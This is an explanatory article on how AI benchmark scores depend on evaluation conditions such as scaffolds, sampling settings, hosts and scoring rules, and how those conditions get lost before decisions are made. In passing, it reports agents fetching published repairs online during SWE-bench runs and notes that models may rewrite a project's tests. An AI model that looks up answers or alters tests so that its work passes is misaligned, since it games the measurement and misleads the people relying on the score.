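# How benchmark results lose their test conditions on the way to a decision: documented cases and remedies

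## What must be known about a benchmark run before its score can be read?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring what a model does with them. Researchers, companies and governments use benchmarks to compare models, and they usually quote the result as a single percentage. That percentage comes from one run, and the same model can score differently on another run of the same benchmark. A run's evaluation conditions are everything apart from the model's ability that can change its score. Without knowing these conditions, a reader may not be able to tell what the percentage measures.

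A benchmark result passes through three stages. First, the instrument, meaning the benchmark and the software and settings used to run it, turns a model's behaviour into a number. Someone then writes the number into a report, which may be a research paper, a leaderboard, or a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's capability and safety tests at release). Finally, someone uses the report to make a decision. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls benchmark evaluations a "measurement instrument" and names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the people who use the reports.

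SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real Python projects that a model has to repair, illustrates each stage. The set-up in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is an example of the instrument. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, puts the model in a sealed Linux container with a copy of the project and a description of the fault. The model can run commands and edit files but cannot reach the internet. Epoch AI also caps the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Unit tests, small programs that check the repaired code, then determine whether the repair counts.

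On September 1, 2026, the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 first with 97.00%, with the name of the agent software, Mini-SWE-agent, in brackets after the model. A software company might use this score to decide whether to move its coding assistant to a newly released model. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, teams without their own tests face weeks of work when a new model comes out, so a leaderboard score is an obvious shortcut.

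A handoff is the point between two stages where a result passes from one team or document to another. Vals AI's line includes the agent software and the date with the score, but both are lost if a manager copies only "97%" into a slide.

### The conditions behind a score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation protocol" to mean the full set of procedures in an evaluation, from choosing items to scoring outputs. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union. A score depends on at least the following parts of the protocol:

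- *Task set version and subset*: the exact list of problems behind the score, with its corrections and exclusions. In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the company presents the 500 problems as a replacement for two earlier sets, SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite. Even the 500 are not always 500. Epoch AI runs 484 of them, because 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and it notes that the GPT-5 result used 477 and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet result 489.
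- *Prompt*: the text that the model receives with each task, including any instructions about the form of the answer. Epoch AI's prompt tells the model to leave the project's tests alone, since a model that rewrites them may produce a sensible repair that the original tests then reject.
- *Harness*: the software that runs the benchmark, sending tasks to the model, collecting its answers and scoring them.
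- *Scaffold*: the software around a model that makes it an agent, giving it tools, instructions and memory between steps. Mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code are scaffolds.
- *Tool permissions*: what the model may use during the test, such as code execution, files or internet access.
- *Sampling settings*: the choices that govern how the model generates answers. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each word, a length limit cuts the answer off, and reasoning effort governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI compared four public code libraries and found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0.
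- *Number of attempts*: how many times the model tries each task. The evaluator also has to choose how to combine the tries.
- *Scoring rule*: how the evaluator judges an output right or wrong and combines the judgements into one number. The rule includes the step that finds the answer in the model's text, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that two such extractors can assign different scores to identical text. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format. Three models scored between 13% and 15% that way, although blind guessing would earn 25%.
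- *Model version*: the exact model, down to its release date or checkpoint (a saved copy of its internal parameters). Names are not enough, because developers reuse them: Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024.
- *Service*: the company or software through which the evaluator reached the model. Some hosts cut answers off earlier than they advertise.

The service can also make a careful record false. When Epoch AI tested an open model on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting did not arrive correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who wrote down "high effort" would have recorded the setting requested rather than the one used in the run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for evaluation results, but evaluators cannot use any format to record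 a condition they don't know about.

Writers in the field disagree on what "harness" and "scaffold" mean. Anthropic separates an "evaluation harness" from an "agent harness (or scaffold)". In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use "harness" to mean the scaffold. They argue that the model and scaffold jointly produce every agent score, so a comparison between models is invalid unless the scaffold is public.

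*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scale of how much work the surrounding software, or scaffold, takes over from the model. It runs from software that performs every critical step while the model only fills in slots, to a model that must do everything, including handing in the finished records. Mean scores are highest, and differences between models vanish, when the software does the most. The paper calls a score uninterpretable without its scaffolding level. That seems right for agents but would be too strong for a plain multiple-choice test, which has hardly any scaffold to report, and Zhang and colleagues restrict their own thesis to long tasks and models of similar strength. Within that range the scaffold matters a lot. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%.

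### One run, two scores

Readers need to know the scoring rule because the same run can produce different scores under different rules. Suppose an evaluator gives a model one attempt at each of 100 tasks. Ten tasks fail to start because their containers crash, and the model solves 54 of the other 90. The score is 54% if the evaluator counts the failed starts as failures, and 60% (54 out of 90) if the evaluator leaves them out.

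Both figures are valid. The lower one is the share of tasks the whole system completed in that run, while the higher one estimates the model's ability by assuming that the ten missing tasks are about as hard as the rest. If the evaluator repaired the containers and ran those ten tasks, the final score would be between 54% and 64%.

A model that solves 54 of 100 tasks, fails 36 and does not start 10 scores 60% if the unstarted tasks are excluded and 54% if they count as failures. A second model that starts all 100 and solves 57 scores 57% either way, so the ranking depends on the rule. Readers who have the first model's three counts can work out both of its percentages and see this, but they cannot tell from "60%" alone that there was a choice of rule.

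Epoch AI has used two rules for handling errors, depending on what it wanted to measure. When it compared the companies that host open models, it retried each question up to three times and scored any remaining error as a wrong answer, because it was also testing the hosts' reliability. For its public results, which are meant to measure the model, it clears the errors before reporting a score, except in what it calls pathological cases.

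Someone using a score to judge risk would also want to know whether it counts refused questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, excludes a model's score on a benchmark when more than 75% of the items cannot be scored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Refusals alone would not exclude that score. If the model had, hypothetically, answered 300 of the remaining 334 questions correctly, its score would be about 90% with refusals left out and 30% with refusals counted as wrong.

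### Several attempts at the same task

Many benchmark results are based on more than one attempt at each task. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If a model has a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 40%. Its pass@4 is about 87%, because the chance that all four attempts fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. The same model's pass^4 is 0.4⁴, or less than 3%.

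This conversion between pass@1 and pass@4 works for a single task but not for a benchmark average. A model that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the other 60% scores 40% on both measures, because further attempts change nothing. Readers therefore need results for each task to convert a published pass@4 back to pass@1.

An evaluator does not know the 0.4 in advance and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that is now standard. The evaluator makes n attempts at each task, where n is at least k, counts the c successes, and computes

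pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then takes the average over all tasks. C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain nothing but failures. With ten attempts and four successes, there are 210 ways to choose four attempts, and 15 of them contain only failures. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 195/210, about 93%.

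Putting the observed success rate of 4 in 10 directly into the earlier formula gives 87%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and gives too low a result when averaged over many repeated runs. A success rate from a few attempts is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors do not cancel because the formula raises the failure rate to the fourth power (here, 0.6⁴). The standard estimator is right on average, though any single estimate can still miss. The two formulas give closer results as n grows relative to k, but for a small n, a reader needs to know which one the evaluator used.

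Both formulas also assume independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) objects to setting n to the number of test cases the evaluator runs on one submitted program, which counts tests of a single attempt as if they were separate attempts.

It matters more who picks the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is equivalent to letting an oracle that already knows the tests choose the best of k attempts. One version of their Codex model solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of them. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, without running the tests, they solved 44.5%. A programmer with a good test suite can therefore get something like the 77.5%, but a user who sees only one suggestion cannot.

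Majority voting can choose an answer without an oracle. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 answers to each question and kept the most common one. This raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or letters, so it does not directly apply to essays or code.

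A vote can fail where pass@k would record a success, because the correct answer has to beat the wrong ones. With five attempts at a question, the 0.4 model has a pass@5 of about 92%. If the question has only two possible answers, all wrong attempts agree, and the vote is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. If no two wrong attempts agree, two correct ones are enough to win, and the vote is right at least 66% of the time. The same model, with the same success rate, can therefore score 32%, 40%, 66% or 92%. In its guidance, the International Network asks evaluators to document the aggregation method along with the metric.

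### Lost conditions and other faults

A test condition is lost when the evaluator knew it, or could have known it, but the reader of the score does not. The score may still have been valid under the original conditions. For example, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but adds that evaluators often do not report their prompt or temperature, which makes the exact cause hard to find. In its later comparison of code libraries, however, Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA Diamond scores generally match independent runs.

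A flawed benchmark is a separate problem from lost test conditions, because a complete account of the run does not fix it. The original SWE-bench had ambiguous task descriptions and tests so specific that they could reject correct repairs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that experts reviewed 1,699 problems to filter out such cases, and that a later audit of 138 problems in the filtered set still found faults. Contamination means that a model was trained on the test questions, or close variants of them, before the run began, so its score partly reflects memory. Deliberate misreporting requires that someone knew a condition and hid or falsified it. In a report, it can look identical to a lost condition, and only evidence about what the reporter knew can distinguish the two.

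Actual cases sometimes combine these problems. An agent with internet access may find a benchmark's solutions online during the test. This is partly a flaw in the benchmark, because its answers were available, and it affects the score much as contamination would, although the model did not learn the answers in training. If the report also omits that the agent had internet access, a test condition is lost, and readers have no reason to suspect any of these problems.

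## How much can a score change when only the test conditions change?

An evaluator can measure how a test condition affects a score by keeping the model fixed and changing only that condition. GPQA Diamond is a good place to start because its questions and answer options are the same everywhere, so mainly the prompt and the sampling settings can vary. Epoch AI listed the prompts in the four code libraries whose default temperatures run from 0 to 1.0. The prompt in EleutherAI's library includes an instruction to think step by step. The one in OpenAI's simple-evals includes the same instruction but also requires a last line in the form "Answer: B". Groq's openbench requires the same last line but omits the instruction to think step by step. The prompt in OpenAI's gpt-oss library contains only the question and a request for a letter at the end.

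Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant, although a six-point gap would look clear on a leaderboard.

### Why six points may be noise

A score on 198 questions is an estimate of what the model would score on an endless supply of similar questions. The standard error is the typical size of the miss. For questions that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

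SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. At 77%, halfway between the two scores, this is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3.0 points for a single run. Two independent runs each have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(3.0² + 3.0²), about 4.2 points.

The six-point gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is 8.3 points. Two runs with no real difference between them would score six or more points apart about 16% of the time. At this level of performance, each run would need about 1,500 questions for a three-point difference to be significant.

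This calculation somewhat overstates the noise because it assumes that each run drew its own questions, whereas Epoch AI used the same 198 every time. A question that is hard in one run is usually hard in the next, so some of the random variation cancels out when two runs are compared. Miller recommends comparing runs question by question for this reason. If the results of two runs had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall to 3.0 points, and a six-point difference would just pass the threshold. But 74% and 80% are the lowest and highest of several results, and the extremes of a group are further apart than two runs picked in advance would usually be. Better evidence comes from Epoch AI's finding that scores varied over about the same range when it didn't change the implementation.

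Repeating the run helps only up to a point, because it averages out the randomness in the answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. This is why Epoch AI's average for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA still had a standard error of three points after 16 runs. Other comparisons have similar problems. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

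### Developers' scores against independent runs

If conditions had a large effect on GPQA Diamond, developers and independent evaluators should often disagree, since they rarely use the same set-up. Epoch AI checked this for one model from each of eight developers. It compared the published score with its own:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
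| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the eight published scores differs significantly from Epoch AI's, and the largest difference is 2.8 points. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that the company endorsed.) A difference had to reach roughly four to six points to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a small bias. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but the average across all eight is only 0.7 points higher, which is too little to matter for most purposes. The ten-point gap for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks like an exception, at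 least among these developers' main models.

### Changing the scaffold

Changing the test conditions often shifts agent benchmark scores by more than noise can explain. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed the SWE-bench Verified score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, by up to 15 points, and that of GPT-5 by up to 11. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is at most 3.2 points. Both maximum changes are more than three times that.

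The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation, ran the same models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro, the harder coding benchmark that OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. Terminus-2 gives the model a bare command line. Codex CLI is OpenAI's own coding product. The results in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also include the developers' published scores:

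| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures, but trails it by 6.2 points when both models run in Terminus-2. The standard error of a difference on these 731 tasks is about 2.6 points, so the first gap could be noise and the second probably isn't.

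The Terminus-2 column is fair in the sense that every model gets the same scaffold, but that doesn't make it the true ranking. GPT models consistently did better in Codex CLI, by as much as 25 points for GPT-5, so a company that plans to use Codex would learn more from the second column. Epoch AI similarly says that a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that anyone who wants to know the most a model can do has to test it in the leading products.

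Some of the largest effects have little to do with how well the model solves the problem. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the model GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks when it had to write its repair as a patch, a text file that lists the changes line by line. One wrong line number or missing line break could make the patch impossible to apply. When the model edited the files directly and the software produced the patch, it solved 71.2%. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report a similar problem with Epoch AI's scaffold, where some models often failed to call the tools, which ended the attempt. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% there, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold, Agentless. Epoch AI and DeepSeek ran their evaluations separately, so other conditions may also have differed.

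### Is it the scaffold or just another run?

Most scaffold comparisons use one run per scaffold, but agents' scores vary a lot from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified without changing anything. For each set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

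Liu and Han (2026) used such reruns as a control in *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is their word for the scaffold). They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without internet access. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold flipped a median of 13% of outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning with nothing changed also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%.

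Liu and Han also ran four of the models on a larger set of 445 tasks. With three scaffolds per model, this gives twelve pairwise comparisons. In eight of them, they could rule out a difference of more than five points, at 90% confidence. Their results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show how easily a single run can mislead. In the first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. An evaluator who had done only the second run would have reported a scaffold effect. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

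Liu and Han found real scaffold effects, but only for particular combinations of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B scored 70.1% in OpenCode and 78–79% in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit, and 34 attempts ended that way, of which 33 failed. Raising the limit recovered some tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. So there may be no general answer to which scaffold is better, and a correction worked out on one model can't be applied to another.

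These results are compatible with the large effects found elsewhere, because Liu and Han tested three mature products that all submit the repair for scoring correctly. Other scaffolds can differ far more, and some of those differences persist over repeated runs. Devstral-2, a coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% over ten runs in a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, and 34.9% over ten runs in another scaffold, R2E-Gym. A rival model, DeepSWE-preview, scored 31.4% and 34.4%. Devstral-2 was therefore 32 points ahead in the first scaffold and about level in the second. DeepSWE-preview had an advantage in R2E-Gym because its developers had trained it there, but it scored only 3 points higher in that scaffold, so most of the change in the gap comes from Devstral-2's lower score.

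Stronger models are not always less sensitive to the scaffold, so the issue may not fade as models improve. In CAIS's figures, the strongest model did gain the least from Codex CLI, with GPT-5.4 up 4 points and the smaller mini and nano versions up 12 and 15. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered a prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive, then tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web searches and files. The largest gap, 28 points, was instead for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, on the harder of two levels.

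Starace's 28-point gap leaves out the many Claude attempts that a software fault stopped. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold, which did worst with Opus on the harder tasks, also had a different web tool from the other two, contrary to the plan, so the gap may come partly from the tool. The study is good evidence that strong models can still be sensitive to the set-up, but much weaker evidence that they are more sensitive than other models.

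### Changing the machine

The score of an agent that runs programs also depends on the computer it runs them on. On February 12, 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified set-up and tested key models again. It reports that performance improved "significantly", but gives no figure for each model. The upgrade changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so their separate effects can't be determined from the re-run. A reader who compared a model's old score with its new one could mistake the upgrade for progress in AI. Epoch AI's default graph now leaves out the old results.

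Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) isolates the effect of how strictly the test software enforces limits on memory and processing power. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The benchmark's developers recommend an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic had treated these amounts as hard ceilings, and its software killed any container that exceeded them, even briefly. The official leaderboard's software tolerated short excesses. Anthropic noticed the difference only because its scores did not match the leaderboard's.

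It then ran the same Claude model with six levels of resources, from the strict ceiling to no limit at all. The score rose by 6 points in total, and the way it rose is informative:

- Between the strict ceiling and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks. The score barely changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway.
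- Between three times the resources and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4. The model could now use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large packages or running memory-hungry tests.

The first step made the test more reliable, and the second made it easier. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a full set of data-science packages and run out of memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore favours models that use little memory, while a generous one favours models that use whatever they are given. Neither limit is wrong, but changing it changes what the benchmark tests, even though the name stays the same.

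On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, raising RAM to five times the baseline added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until they know the configurations match. Given the run-to-run spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, even a 3-point threshold seems low when each model was run only once.

### Changing the host

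An evaluator testing an open model can choose among many companies that host it. Epoch AI tested five models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs for each host. Every model's score differed between hosts, by more for some models than for others. Epoch AI considers the host the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models.

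The causes were mostly ordinary technical failures. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Some returned empty answers or cut answers off before the limit Epoch AI had set. A few requests timed out after ten minutes, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Since failed requests counted as wrong answers, part of the difference in scores reflects the hosts' reliability rather than the quality of the answers. Hosts also did noticeably worse with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want scores for newly released models.

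The programming interface used to reach a model can also change its score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own interface and the common standard. Both developers are making claims about their own products and have an interest in making the interface they recommend look good.

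### Which tests are robust and which are fragile

A test's scores are fairly robust to changes in conditions when the model answers a fixed question once, has enough tokens to finish, and gives its answer in a form the scorer reliably recognises. GPQA Diamond meets these conditions for current models. Epoch AI notes that prompts affect scores on such tests less with modern reasoning models than they did with earlier models.

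Small changes in test conditions can have a large effect on agent scores because each step depends on the ones before it. If a task requires 50 correct steps in a row, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 36%. A change in conditions that shifts per-step accuracy by one percentage point can therefore shift the final score by about 25 points. This calculation exaggerates the effect because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but 50 steps is a realistic length. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent.

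Chance differences build up in the same way. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of one agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow different strategies. Even at temperature 0, tiny rounding differences in the software that runs the model can cause this divergence. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where agents operate business software, one model's runs on a single task earned from 0 to 68% of the available points, although every run began from an identical state. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications and least on simple tasks in a single application.

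Deliberate changes to the set-up also seem to affect scores most on long tasks. *SpatialBench* (2025) tests agents on the analysis of biological data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic scaffold, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a scaffold called Latch, and the gains came mainly on tasks with many steps. Temperature made no detectable difference to gpt-oss on GPQA, but it can change an agent's score a lot. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at 0 in the same scaffold. Devstral-2 scored about the same at 0.2 and 0, so evaluators can't assume that temperature will affect an agent's score, or that it won't.

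Scores also depend on whether a model can look up published answers. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair in 71% of attempts, and Liu and Han discarded those runs. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the company restricted access to the internet and the project's history.

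Some tests use a second model to grade the answers or simulate the customer. Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score.

Even a robust test can give a misleading score if the conditions are bad enough. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, but some hosts allow fewer. Epoch AI excluded those hosts from its comparison because they would have cut the model off before it could answer.

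## Where do the conditions get lost between the run and the decision?

The invented 100-task run can illustrate how test conditions get lost. Model A, the model with the ten crashed tasks, scores 60% when those tasks are excluded and 54% when they are included. Its rival, Model B, scores 57% either way. Suppose Model A's developer releases it and a software company has to choose between the two models. The result passes through five documents before the company decides.

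### One run in five documents

While the test runs, the harness logs the outcome of every task, including the ten crashes, and the settings that someone chose, such as the scaffold and the length limit. The log doesn't include the temperature, because nobody set one and the service applied its own default.

An engineer then adds the row "Model A, 60%, 90 tasks" to her team's results table. She regards the crashes as a fault of the machines, so she leaves those tasks out of the average. She doesn't list the scaffold because every model in the table ran in the same one, and a column of identical entries wouldn't help her colleagues. Readers outside the team use other scaffolds, so they would need to know which one she used.

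To compare Model A with its rival, the writer of the system card copies Model B's 57% from the report that B's developer published. He adds a footnote that A's average covers only the tasks that started. The designer of the launch chart turns the two numbers into bars, which have room only for a model name and a number, so the chart omits the footnote. A manager at the software company sees the chart and writes a memo recommending Model A.

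| Document | What it contains about the result | What has gone | Can a reader work out the 54%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log file | 54 solved, 36 failed, 10 not started | The temperature, which nobody set | Yes |
| Results table | 60%, 90 tasks | The crashes, the scaffold, the length limit | Yes, if they know the benchmark has 100 tasks |
| System card | 60% next to 57%, with a footnote | The number of tasks | No |
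| Launch chart | Two bars, 60 and 57 | The footnote | No |
| Decision memo | "Model A is better at coding" | Both scores | No |

The first false statement in this chain is in the memo, and each omission made sense to the person who made it. But if failed starts count as failures, Model A trails Model B by three points. No later reader can work this out once the writer of the system card leaves out the number 90, even though his footnote names the scoring rule. Neither ranking means much, because the standard error of a difference on 100 tasks is about seven points, which the manager also can't see from the chart.

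### Settings that never reached the log

Some conditions are already missing from the original record of a run. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that collects published evaluation results and flags missing information. One of the paper's worked examples is a real record from Writer, an AI company that tested Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA Diamond. The record gives the score to sixteen decimal places (equivalent to 167 correct answers out of 198), the harness version and the time of the run to the second, but the field for generation settings is empty. A reader can't tell from the empty field whether Writer used the defaults or chose settings that were left out of the file.

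An evaluator can also lose a condition that nobody thought of as a setting. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a harness from Stanford University, and compared the results with the official records answer by answer. On one test, the two runs used the same procedure but had no questions in common, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly above zero. They could find these faults because HELM had published the individual answers, whereas a table of averages would have shown a low score with no reason to doubt it.

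Even a recorded condition can become ambiguous later. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examines the papers that introduced twelve well-known benchmarks, eight of them for agents. Several of the agent papers identify the test environment by a tag, a label such as "latest" that its owner can move to a different software image at any time. A digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, would keep identifying the same image, but none of the eight papers gives one. The name of a commercial model can also come to refer to a different model, so a paper that reports a score for "gpt-4o" without the date of the run leaves readers unsure which model was tested.

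### Names, footnotes and copied scores

A benchmark's name often refers to more than one test. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the benchmarks that eleven developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. One of the most popular was LiveCodeBench, a programming test whose task set changes over time. When an announcement gave no date for it, they had to infer the version from the model's release date and the footnotes. Anyone who copied only the benchmark's name and score from such an announcement would have left out the information they used to infer the version.

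Baack and colleagues also merged variants such as "HumanEval Pass@1" and "HumanEval", a set of programming problems, under one name. That is reasonable for counting which benchmarks are popular, but the merged name omits the number of attempts, and a reader would be wrong to assume it refers to a single scoring rule. Their study covers launch announcements and excludes model cards, the technical documents that often accompany a release, so it can't establish how many of the missing versions were available elsewhere.

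The name of a metric can be just as ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and researchers use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. It is

perplexity = exp(total loss / N)

where the total loss adds up the model's prediction errors over the text, and N is the length of the text. Some scripts count the length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues show that the same total loss for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A researcher who used one script before compression and the other afterwards would see what looks like serious damage, even if compression had changed nothing.

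Cost gives evaluators a reason to run only part of the benchmark they name. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and WebArena, a test of web browsing, has 812. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that running an agent on sets this large costs thousands of dollars per model. They accept the use of a subset if the evaluator reports it. They began their audit after finding two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they knew that the scaffolds differed but still couldn't tell which score to cite.

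These problems get worse when someone copies a score into a comparison table. The table omits the score's test conditions and lists it beside scores from other set-ups, as happened with Model B's 57%. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) studied 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. In eight, they reran every model under one set-up. Most of the remaining ten gave no source for their comparison scores.

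Copying scores is sometimes the only option, for instance when the other model is no longer available. Of the 22 reports, 18 mixed copied scores with new runs, so readers of their tables need to know which scores are which. Two language models did the coding for Türkoğlu's study, a third settled disagreements, and no human has checked the results. The first two agreed well on copied scores (Cohen's kappa was 0.73, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample comes from a single software library and includes only models whose documentation links to a paper. Because this leaves out the least documented models, reporting may be worse overall than the study found.

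### Why people pass on the conclusion without the evidence

Organisation theory offers an explanation. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and then passing on the conclusion instead of the evidence. The recipients can hardly judge whether the conclusion is right, so they have to trust whoever drew it. They then treat it as a fact in their own reasoning. March and Simon did not see this as purely harmful. If everyone forwarded all the evidence, nobody would have time to read it, and the person closest to the evidence is often the best judge of it.

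The engineer in the 100-task example absorbed uncertainty when she decided that the crashes were not the model's fault. Her decision was defensible. The writer of the system card then made a second judgement, that the two developers' scores were comparable. The manager who read "60" on the chart didn't know that anyone had made either judgement.

This explanation is borrowed, and none of the audits of AI benchmarks tests it. Some of what Reuel and colleagues heard in interviews fits it well. All the policy specialists they spoke to wanted clear takeaways from evaluation results because they have little time to piece together the technical details. But the researchers interviewed only about a dozen people in all, from their own networks.

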